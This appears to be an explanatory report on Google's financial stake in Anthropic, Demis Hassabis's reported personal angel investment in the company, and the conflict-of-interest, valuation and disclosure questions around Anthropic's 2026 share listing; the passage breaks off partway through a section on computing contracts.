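# Google's Investment in Anthropic and Demis Hassabis's Personal Stake

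## Google, Anthropic and Hassabis: who they are and how such deals work

Google part-owns, finances and supplies Anthropic, which builds competing AI models. After Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, Google held about 13 percent of the company's stock. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes that figure from the prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In May 2026 the Financial Times, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor*, reported that Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google's AI laboratory, had also privately backed Anthropic in its early days.

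### The companies

Alphabet is Google's parent company, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. Writers on the subject mostly use the two names interchangeably. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), does the same in its decision on the partnership, *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

Google Cloud, a division of Google, rents computing power and software to other organizations. Its customers can use TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips that Google designs for training and running AI models, and Vertex AI, a platform that offers models from Google and other developers. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, develops the Gemini family of AI models, runs the Gemini app and does longer-term research.

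Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021, develops the Claude family of models. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of seven co-founders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors, as Zinner explains. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of that vote. No outside investor can therefore take over the board by buying ordinary shares.

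Until 2026 Anthropic was a private company and published little about its finances. On June 1, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). The public version followed on October 26 with 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Google, Amazon and the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, as the law allows for confidential details that are not material. The missing details include chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

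Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are competing families of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that their developers can adapt to many tasks. The CMA found in 2024 that the two companies overlapped in developing such models and in selling access to them through an API, which lets another firm's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. They also overlapped in chatbots, where the Gemini app is an alternative to the Claude app. The CMA identified AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, as an emerging area of overlap.

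Google Cloud also sells businesses access to Claude through Vertex AI, alongside Google's own model, Gemini, so it can earn money from customers who choose Claude over Gemini. Anthropic also sells Claude directly and through Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent of Vertex AI.

### Hassabis's positions

Hassabis made commercial video games before co-founding DeepMind in London in 2010. He was its chief executive from the start and sold it to Google in 2014. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, presents the sale as the choice of a wealthy parent company whose money let DeepMind's scientists do basic research without worrying much about revenue. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman later tried to make DeepMind independent again, with a pledge of money from the investor Reid Hoffman. Their lawyers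 and bankers pressed Google for three years without success.

When Anthropic began in 2021, Hassabis led one of two big AI research groups inside Alphabet. The other was Google Brain, part of Google's research division. Pichai merged them in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Pichai and Hassabis's announcement, *Google DeepMind*, gave Hassabis the task of developing Google's most capable general AI systems, which would power its next products. This considerably widened his job, making him responsible for the models Google would sell in competition with Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Google announced its Gemini models that December.

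Hassabis also founded and still leads Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to look for new drugs. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* places the reshuffle in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over Gemini and reports to Pichai. According to the memos from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis handed over daily management but did not leave. Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu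 and the laboratory's other leaders. Pichai added that he would also advise on "models and research."

Hassabis was therefore chief executive of Google DeepMind when the Financial Times reported his stake in Anthropic, but he no longer holds that job. A judgment about the stake has to specify which period it covers, because his two jobs involve different decisions.

### What each kind of deal gives its holder

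An angel investor is a person who puts their own money into a company at an early stage, usually for a small share of it. They might hold ordinary shares with votes, shares without votes, or a loan that later turns into shares. If the company grows, the investor shares in the gain, but they can usually turn it into cash only when somebody buys the company or it lists on an exchange. While the company is private, an angel learns about it mostly from its founders or from any reports the investment agreement promises. Once it is public, anyone can read its published accounts. Unlike in the corporate arrangements below, any gain from an angel stake goes to the individual, not their employer.

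A nonvoting share lets an investor profit from a company without having a say in how it is run. Anthropic's Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each. Its Class N shares carry the same economic rights but generally no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners. If such a partner sells its Class N shares to a buyer that isn't an affiliate, they generally turn into Class A shares, so the partner can sell them at the price of voting shares. Giving up the vote matters less at Anthropic than it would at most companies, because the founders outvote all the Class A holders combined.

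Investors often sign separate agreements with a company, which can give even a shareholder without votes a right to be heard. The CMA found that one such agreement, a side letter first signed in 2022, entitled Google to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. These rights give an investor information and perhaps some influence, and the CMA accepted that in principle they could help an investor sway a company's commercial policy. Because they come from a contract, they don't appear in a count of votes.

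A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Until it converts, its holder is a creditor and has no vote. The company owes the money back, usually with interest, and in a bankruptcy creditors are paid before shareholders. A lender can still have influence if the borrower depends on the loan. The CMA's guidelines give the example of a lender who threatens to withdraw credit unless the company follows a particular policy.

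The conversion terms determine who gains when the share price moves. A note that converts into 100 shares gives its holder $1,000 of stock if the shares are worth $10 each at conversion, and $2,000 if they are worth $20. An investor who has instead agreed to spend $1,000 at the market price gets 100 shares at $10 but only 50 at $20. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that Anthropic's listing involved both arrangements. Amazon held notes that converted into a fixed number of shares, while Google and six other companies had agreed to spend fixed sums at the offer price. The offer price was above the expected range, so Amazon's claim rose in value and the other companies' money bought fewer shares.

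Under a cloud contract, the supplier provides computing power and the customer pays for it, whether or not the customer makes a profit. Neither party gains a stake in the other. Large contracts often include a minimum commitment, an amount the customer must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. The supplier's income from the contract is steadier than the return on a share.

The supplier may also learn a lot about its customer. It knows how much capacity the customer uses, and if it sells the customer's product on its own platform, it can see those sales in the bills. Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers can reveal much more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that at least one cloud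 company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. It also cited a document that described a partnership as a view, years ahead, of what AI developers would need from data centers. The FTC removed names to protect business secrets, so neither finding is evidence about Google in particular.

In circular financing, a company invests in a customer and gets some of the money back as revenue. FTC staff, who call it circular spending, noted that it may reduce what the investor stands to lose. One cloud company in their study reasoned that if its partner could not pay, it could resell the equipment or use it internally. According to Rijo, Broadcom has agreed to accept promissory notes from Anthropic instead of cash as rent for its chips, which makes Broadcom both lender and lessor. When the Google scientist Jeff Dean left in August 2026 to start an AI company, Discovery Loop, Google also became both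 an investor in it and its cloud provider. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) said this sounded "a bit like circular financing."

A company that holds several of these claims has interests that can conflict. Google gains as a shareholder when Anthropic becomes more valuable, and as a supplier when Anthropic spends more on computing, even if that spending cuts into Anthropic's profits. As the maker of Gemini, it gains when a customer switches from Claude to Gemini. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google recovers part of the loss through its shares and Anthropic's cloud payments, but how much depends on the terms of each deal. A person with an angel stake has a simpler interest, because the investment pays off if Anthropic does well, whatever happens to Gemini.

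### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest arises when a private interest could affect how someone does their job. The idea applies most naturally to individuals. Google invested in Anthropic on its own account, and the usual complaint about such holdings is that they weaken competition, which is a matter for competition law. Hassabis's reported stake belongs to him personally, while his job is to serve Alphabet, and conflict-of-interest rules were designed for this kind of situation.

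Suppose a school employee buys the canteen's food and owns part of a local bakery. If the bakery bids for the school's bread contract and the employee chooses the winner, the conflict of interest is actual. This is true even if the employee picks the best offer, because the term describes a person's position and does not imply misconduct. If the school bakes its own bread and has no plans to change, the conflict is only potential, because no current decision affects the employee's private interest. It would become actual when the school asked for bids. If the employee owns no part of the bakery and merely shares a surname with its owner, the conflict is apparent, because parents who see the name on the delivery van may suspect favoritism. The school may still want to address it, since suspicion can damage trust in an honest decision.

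The remedies differ too. An employee with an actual conflict can sell the stake or let somebody else make the decision. Most workplaces expect employees at least to tell their employer, and for a potential conflict that may be enough. An apparent conflict may need only a public explanation. Changing jobs can also change the type of conflict. If the employee moves to the school library, the bakery shares no longer matter to their daily work, unless canteen colleagues still ask them for advice about bread.

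The AI industry has had such cases before. Hoffman, who had offered to help DeepMind leave Google, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

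## What is known about Hassabis's personal stake

Public knowledge of Hassabis's stake in Anthropic comes from one newspaper article. On May 19, 2026, the Financial Times described him as an early investor with "a previously undisclosed stake." It attributed this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter," who said he was an angel investor. The article cited no documents and gave no figures for the investment.

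### The Financial Times report

The stake appears only in the opening of the article. Most of the rest is about people who once worked for Hassabis and have since started companies. Former DeepMind researchers had founded more than a dozen companies since 2021 and raised at least $14 billion, according to the data firms PitchBook and Dealroom. The newspaper treated Hassabis's investment in Anthropic as a sign of his influence across the industry. It called Anthropic a key rival and mentioned Google's own investment, but did not raise a possible conflict of interest.

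People close to Anthropic also told the Financial Times that Dario Amodei considers Hassabis a role model, which may help explain why Anthropic would have welcomed his money. This is not evidence that Hassabis advised the company or had any say in running it, and the newspaper did not suggest that he had.

The article lists three other businesses in which Hassabis is an angel investor. The first is Inflection AI, which his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman launched before joining Microsoft in 2024. The second is Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a longtime collaborator. The third is Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start companies and was co-founded by Matt Clifford, a longtime associate of Hassabis. Clifford is also the article's main source on Hassabis's "soft power at Google and beyond," and the newspaper disclosed the financial tie between them.

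Hassabis had close working ties or a long association with the founders of the other three companies, but Amodei came to Anthropic from OpenAI, so the Anthropic investment looks less like support for a departing colleague. The newspaper also named several well-funded companies started by former DeepMind employees, including Mistral and Reflection AI, but did not report that Hassabis had invested in them.

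Google told the newspaper that it was "impressive to see Google DeepMind alumni building impactful new ventures" and that investors clearly valued experience at the laboratory. Its comment did not address the stake, and the article includes no comment on the stake from Hassabis or Anthropic.

Other outlets soon repeated the story. Semafor took it as evidence of how concentrated power is at the top of the AI industry. Jones joked in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder* that Hassabis was playing all sides. Both relied on the Financial Times for the fact of the investment, so neither article independently confirms it. It is still reasonable to accept that Hassabis invested, because the Financial Times had more than one source and none of the parties appears to have disputed its report in the six months since.

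### What the report leaves open

The Financial Times did not report how much Hassabis invested or what percentage of Anthropic he received. The term "angel investor" does not imply an upper limit on either, and even a small share of Anthropic can be worth a great deal of money.

The date of the investment is also missing, and it affects how the investment looks. "Early" could mean 2021, when Anthropic had no product, or after April 2023, when Hassabis was already in charge of Google's competing models.

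It is also unclear whether Hassabis still owns the shares. The newspaper wrote that he "was" an early investor, which could mean he has sold them, but the same sentence called the investment a stake, which suggests he has not. He could also have kept only some of the shares, since private companies sometimes let early investors sell part of their holdings before a listing.

The article gives no evidence of whether Google knew about Hassabis's stake, which is the most important missing fact for judging a conflict of interest. "Previously undisclosed" means that the public had not heard of the stake. Hassabis could have told Google in 2021 and received permission, which many companies require for an investment in a competitor, or he could have told nobody.

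Hassabis, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have filled any of these gaps since. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind 11 weeks after the article, but no public evidence connects the two events. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 prompted reporters to look again at who owned the company, but they focused mainly on other people, and no figure for Hassabis's holding seems to have emerged. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, featured the co-founders, early employees, Amazon and Google. Euronews' *It's all about the money* (2026) highlighted celebrity backers such as the actor Ashton Kutcher and the musician will.i.am.

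### Who put up Anthropic's early money

Young companies usually raise money in successive rounds, labeled with letters, and each round has its own price per share. On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first round, the Series A, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It also named James McClave, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as investors, and said there were others.

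Those two words could include Hassabis, and some websites say they do. Everhem's *Why Demis Hassabis Investing in Anthropic Changes How We View the AI Race*, for example, counts him among the Series A investors but does not cite a source. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Financial Times supports this, though the Series A is a plausible guess for an early angel investor.

In April 2022, when it had around 40 staff, Anthropic raised $580 million in a Series B round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. Two of Bankman-Fried's associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. This time Anthropic did not add "and others" to its list of investors, but it did not describe the list as complete.

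The Series C in May 2023 brought in many more professional investors. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, joined Anthropic's board in connection with the round. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists more than 60 participants, from large venture funds to private individuals.

Forge does not list Hassabis as an investor in any of these rounds, but this is only weak evidence that he did not invest. The lists contain obvious errors. McClave appears twice in the Series A, once as James and once as Jim, and one fund appears twice in the Series C under slightly different spellings. An angel can also invest through a fund or a holding company, which keeps their name off such lists.

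### Schmidt's stake as a comparison

The closest comparison is Schmidt, another senior Google figure who backed Anthropic early with his own money. The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that he owned about 1 percent of the company after investing tens of millions of dollars in the Series A. Those figures also came from unnamed people, and Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment. Bloomberg could not establish whether he had sold any shares.

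Schmidt had left Alphabet's board in 2019, two years before he invested in Anthropic, whereas Hassabis worked for Alphabet throughout Anthropic's early years. Anthropic also named Schmidt as an investor at the time, although the size of his investment became public only later.

### What a Series A investment could be worth

Because nobody has reported what Hassabis paid, the calculation uses hypothetical investments of $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million. It assumes the investor bought in the Series A at the same price as the other investors and never sold. It also assumes each Series A share became one ordinary share, apart from a later stock split. The results are before tax.

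Two data companies that work from corporate filings agree on the entry price. Forge lists it as $2.57 a share, and Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) gives the more exact $2.5656. Forge estimates that Anthropic was worth $623 million at that price, including the new money. Bloomberg used PitchBook's lower valuation of $461 million. The calculation uses the filing price because that price determines how many shares an investor received.

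That price needs adjusting for a stock split. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic split each Class A and Class N share into ten, according to Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site. The Series A shares belonged to a different class, but valuations before and after the split indicate that the older investors' holdings grew in the same proportion. In May investors paid $589.01 a share in a round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which implies about 1.6 billion shares. In November Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public at $83 each. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The number of shares could hardly have grown elevenfold in six months unless the split applied to nearly all shareholders.

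After the split, the Series A price is equivalent to about 25.7 cents. Dividing $83 by that gives the return:

$83 ÷ $0.25656 ≈ 323.5

Each dollar invested in the Series A was therefore worth about $323.50 at the listing price. The value of the whole company rose much more, by a factor of about 2,400, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares to later investors and employees, which diluted the existing ones. It had the equivalent of about 2.4 billion shares after the Series A and 18 billion at the listing, so an investor who started with 1 percent and bought no more would have ended with about 0.13 percent.

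| Hypothetical investment | Share of Anthropic after the Series A | Share at the listing | Value at $83 a share | Value if made in the Series B instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.008% | 0.001% | $16 million | $3.7 million |
| $500,000 | 0.08% | 0.01% | $162 million | $37 million |
| $5 million | 0.8% | 0.11% | $1.6 billion | $370 million |

The percentages in the table refer to the Series A. The last column is included because the round Hassabis invested in is unknown. Series B and Series C investors paid $11.23 a share before the split, more than four times the Series A price, so their gains are correspondingly smaller. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that the shares rose on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17. At that price, every value in the table would be 17 percent higher.

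Schmidt's case offers a rough test of the method. One percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion. At a return of 323.5 to one, he would have needed to invest about $46 million in the Series A, which agrees with Bloomberg's "tens of millions." A calculation that ignored dilution would give only about $6 million, which is too low to fit Bloomberg's report.

But the match is not perfect. A $46 million investment would be more than a third of a round that somebody else led. Schmidt may have added to his holding later, since Forge lists Innovation Endeavors, one of his investment firms, in both the Series A and the Series C. The 1 percent figure is also rounded and comes from unnamed sources. The test supports the general scale of the values in the table but cannot confirm them to the nearest million.

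The listing did not have to disclose Hassabis's stake. A US prospectus must name outside shareholders who hold more than 5 percent of the voting shares. All the Series A shares together came to about 2.7 percent of Anthropic at the listing, so one angel investor from that round would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also identifies stockholders who planned to sell shares in the offering, but an early investor who was keeping his shares would have no reason to be among them.

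## What Google owns in Anthropic and on what terms

Google's stake in Anthropic is much better documented than Hassabis's. By the time Anthropic completed its listing on November 20, 2026, Google had paid about $33 billion for 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at the listing price. Google had also agreed to provide up to $10 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions.

### The first $3 billion

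Most accounts date Google's first investment to 2023, but it may have come slightly earlier, since the CMA found that the companies first signed their side letter in 2022.

The size of Google's stake in Anthropic stayed secret until The New York Times saw it in court documents in 2025. According to Data Center Dynamics, the documents showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and had invested more than $3 billion over several rounds. Google could own no more than 15 percent, and it had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings. The US Justice Department had by then dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

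Google was due to invest another $750 million that September through convertible debt. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that a year later, on September 30, 2026, Amazon held every outstanding Anthropic note. So if Google did invest, Anthropic had repaid the debt or converted it into shares by then.

### The April 2026 plan

On April 24, 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger commitment from Google. Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The deal also expanded the computing capacity Google would supply. Earlier that week, Amazon had announced a similar investment of $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*.

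Google invested the first $10 billion in April at a valuation of $350 billion. Investors in a February funding round had used the same figure, which excluded the money they were putting in. At the end of May a new round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so Google's April shares more than doubled in value in about five weeks. Timing may explain much of this apparent bargain. A related agreement between the two companies dates from March 2026, so they were probably negotiating when February's price was the latest available.

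Google's other $30 billion depended on operating and financial milestones, and Google could pay it out until 2030. Rijo reports that Google can tie this money to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

Anthropic received the first part of the conditional money quickly. Alphabet's remaining commitment fell from $30 billion at the end of March to $20 billion at the end of June, according to *谷歌(GOOGL.US)所持Anthropic股份估值飙升至1240亿美元 助推二季度利润首破千亿大关* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, which implies that Google paid about $10 billion in the second quarter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google contributed several billion dollars to the May funding round under its earlier commitment, so at least some of the $10 billion went into that round.

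### How Google used its option at the listing

Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, listed up to $20 billion of notes that Google had agreed to buy but had not bought by June 30. This is consistent with the "up to $40 billion" announced in April, because Google had paid half by the end of June. *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters summary republished by KSL, mentioned the $40 billion and the initial $10 billion but not the second payment.

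According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), the prospectus also described an option from the March agreement for Google to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock in a private sale at the listing price. Any purchase would reduce the funding left under the financing agreement, so the option could change when and how Google paid but could not raise the total above $40 billion.

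Under the financing agreement, Anthropic can request money and must meet conditions to get it. The option, by contrast, let Google decide whether to buy shares and did not require Anthropic to reach a milestone first.

Google had not used the option when Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). The next amendment, on November 10, named Google as one of seven companies that would buy $26 billion of Class N stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) noted that Google's purchase would partly fund investments it had already promised. Google used the option in full when the sale closed on November 20. It paid about $10 billion, and the remaining financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner.

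At $83 a share, Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares, nearly two-fifths of the 313,253,007 that Anthropic sold to the seven companies.

The purchase gave Anthropic the cash immediately and removed the conditions on that part of the money, but it did not increase the total funding Anthropic could expect from Google. The chipmaker AMD made a similar swap with $2.5 billion it had already promised. The two purchases account for $12.5 billion of the $26 billion sale, so only about half was new funding.

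| When | Amount | Terms | Status after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | More than $3 billion | Several funding rounds | Paid |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | Cash at a $350 billion valuation | Paid |
| By June 30, 2026 | About $10 billion | First part of the conditional $30 billion | Paid |
| November 20, 2026 | About $10 billion | Option to buy shares at $83 each | Paid |
| Until 2030 | Up to $10 billion | Depends on milestones | Not yet paid |

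The payments in the table agree with a separate count in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which put Google's investment at about $23 billion before the listing and $33 billion after it.

Each $10 billion bought a smaller part of the company than the one before. In April, $10 billion was worth about 2.6 percent of Anthropic at a valuation that included the new money. It would have bought about 1 percent at the May valuation, and it bought about 0.7 percent in November. Google owned about 14 percent in early 2025 and 13.4 percent after the listing, so it spent some $30 billion to keep its percentage roughly level while Anthropic issued shares to others.

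### Limits on Google's influence

All of Google's shares are Class N, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a charter change that would harm that class in particular. That vote could help Google protect the value of its shares, but it would not let Google choose directors or block ordinary business decisions.

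Google would not control Anthropic even if it held voting shares, because the founders have 50.1 percent of the general vote and the trust has a majority of board seats. But Google gave up the chance to be an important minority voter when it accepted Class N stock.

Google's contract also limits how much of Anthropic it may own. Press reports usually put the cap at 15 percent, while Cape Fear Advisors gives 14.99 percent. The cap seems unlikely to affect the remaining $10 billion. If it applies to the shares outstanding after the listing, Google could buy about 270 million more before reaching it. Ten billion dollars would buy that many only if the share price fell to about $37, assuming Anthropic issued no other shares.

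The contract may measure the percentage differently. Amazon has a 12 percent cap on converting its notes, yet it owned 14.6 percent of the outstanding stock after the listing. Amazon's cap must therefore use another measure, perhaps one that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. If Google's cap works the same way, Google has even more room to buy.

The 2025 court documents ruled out a board seat or observer for Google, and there is no sign that it has gained either since. It is unclear whether the listing ended Google's right under the side letter to consult Anthropic's managers. Companies often end private investors' information rights when they go public, partly because securities law restricts what they can tell some shareholders before others.

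Google also has some influence as a funder because it can refuse a funding request if Anthropic has not met the conditions. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing also weakened this influence. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales after costs, nearly 12 times what it can still request from Google. Google's remaining money would cover only a small part of Anthropic's large bills, which include about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 30.

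### What the stake is worth

Google's share count and the listing price give the value of its stake:

1.77 billion shares × $83 ≈ $147 billion

Subtracting the $33 billion Google paid leaves a gain of about $114 billion before tax. Almost all of this gain comes from shares Google bought before the listing. The November purchase accounts for 30 percent of the money it has invested but only about 7 percent of its shares. By November 20, when the stock closed at $88.91, the stake's value had risen to about $157 billion.

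Taking 13.4 percent of the whole company's reported valuation overstates the value of Google's stake by more than a third. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gives the valuation most of the press used, and 13.4 percent of that is about $201 billion.

The two figures are based on different share counts. Google's 13.4 percent is its portion of the stock outstanding after the listing, about 13.2 billion shares worth $1.1 trillion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so it must include shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. Amazon's unconverted notes account for about 1.5 billion of those additional shares, and stock promised to employees probably makes up much of the rest. If Anthropic issued them all, Google would own slightly less than 10 percent.

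The 13.4 percent figure also leaves out the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks that managed the offering, had the option to buy. They bought all of them, which reduced Google's stake to about 13.25 percent. Google still owned the same number of shares, so the value of its holding did not change.

Estimates from before the listing have similar problems. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, calculated about $135 billion by taking 14 percent of the $965 billion valuation. In July, a 金融界 headline put the stake at about $124 billion, but the article says this was the value of all Alphabet's investments in private companies. An unnamed source said Anthropic accounted for most of it.

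Google's stake appears to have had a lower value in that period when calculated from its number of shares. Excluding the shares it bought at the listing, Google had about 1.65 billion. Investors in the May round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, adjusted for the later stock split, which values Google's holding at about $97 billion. That fits the source's description, since it is more than three-quarters of Alphabet's $124.3 billion in private investments.

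Press totals that combine Amazon's and Google's stakes should be read with the same care. Lichtenberg counted 1.94 billion Anthropic shares held by Amazon, worth about $161 billion. Adding Google's shares brings the total to 28 percent of Anthropic's outstanding stock, worth about $308 billion. The two companies had invested about $51 billion, so their combined paper gain was roughly $260 billion, of which Google's part was less than half.

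These totals leave out Amazon's unconverted notes, which would add about $128 billion at the listing price. If Amazon converted them all, it would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic and Google's share would fall to about 12 percent, for a combined total of about 36 percent. The usual comparison of 14.6 percent for Amazon and 13.4 percent for Google therefore understates the gap between them.

### How Alphabet accounts for its gains

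Shares in a private company have no daily market price. US accounting rules let an investor record them at cost and update the value when someone buys similar shares at a different price. Each time Anthropic raised money at a higher share price, Alphabet could therefore report a gain without selling anything.

These gains have greatly increased Alphabet's reported profits. In the first quarter of 2026, about $28.7 billion of its $62.6 billion profit came from revaluing its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the second quarter, investments contributed about $77.1 billion after tax to its net income of $112.1 billion, according to 金融界.

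The second-quarter gains came from SpaceX as well as Anthropic (Roytburg, 2026). Alphabet owns about 6 percent of SpaceX, the rocket company, which listed its shares in June. The available figures do not show exactly how much came from each.

Alphabet reported a loss of $8.66 billion on its equity investments in the third quarter, and its net income fell 24 percent even though its operating income rose 30 percent, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The loss shows how quickly paper gains can reverse, but it probably did not come from Anthropic. Amazon changed the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by only $39 million that quarter because there was no significant new price to base it on. A fall in the value of Alphabet's listed investments is more likely.

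Lichtenberg writes that Alphabet has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its "private stake." That figure probably includes gains on other private companies, because Google's Anthropic shares had cost about $23 billion and were worth about $97 billion at the May price, a gain of about $74 billion.

Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, found it interesting that Alphabet and others could control or influence the value of one of their own assets. His concern is reasonable because an investor that pays a higher price for new shares can also raise the value of the shares it already owns. But Google did not set Anthropic's price alone. In April, it invested at a valuation that other investors had already accepted. Four investment firms led the May round, and each put in more than $2 billion, according to Bloomberg.

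The listing makes it harder for any one investor to influence the price. It will also make Alphabet's profits depend more directly on the stock market. At $83, the shares that Google already owned were worth about $40 billion more than at the May price. Class N shares do not trade, but Google can generally sell them as Class A shares, so the two classes should be worth about the same. If Alphabet values its stake at the market price, each $1 change in Anthropic's stock will raise or lower Alphabet's pretax profit by about $1.8 billion.

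### How the two companies disclose the stake

Alphabet does not name Anthropic anywhere in its 2026 securities filings, according to a comparison Cape Fear Advisors made before the listing. Alphabet describes the recipient of its $20 billion funding commitment only as "a private company" and attributes its investment gains largely to an unnamed private company. The amounts and timing make it clear that this is Anthropic, but readers need other sources to work that out.

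Cape Fear Advisors compared 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data center hosts. Companies that depended heavily on Anthropic for revenue tended to name it in at least one filing. Anthropic's minimum spending with Google equals only about 4 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue, which may explain why Alphabet did not name Anthropic as a customer.

This explanation is harder to reconcile with the size of the investment. Alphabet's private holdings were worth about 31 percent of its annual revenue, and most of that value was in Anthropic. Amazon's Anthropic holdings were worth about 33 percent of its revenue, and Amazon named the company. Alphabet may not have been legally required to do so, since the rules generally require a company to report the value of its investments but not to list each one. Still, not naming Anthropic made the stake harder for Alphabet's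 shareholders to follow. The phrase "a private company" stopped being accurate when Anthropic went public, so Alphabet's next annual report will have to describe it differently.

Anthropic discloses much more about Google, but not in the prospectus's pages on principal shareholders and related parties, where readers would normally look for a large shareholder. Anthropic identifies large holders there by their voting stock, so it omits Google, which owns over 13 percent of the company but none of its voting stock. It omits Amazon for the same reason.

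This follows from the legal definition and does not mean Anthropic concealed the relationship. The prospectus gives the size of Google's stake, describes the option and includes the financing agreement as an exhibit. Anthropic also warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors," and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

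## What computing power Google supplies and what Anthropic pays for it

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, nearly three times what Google has invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic. The companies announced most of the computing capacity in three steps between October 2025 and April 2026.

### The three announcements

Anthropic had already used Google's TPUs for several years when it decided in October 2025 to rent far more of them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, the plan covered up to one million chips and was worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic expected it to bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. Gigawatts here measure the electrical power the equipment can draw.

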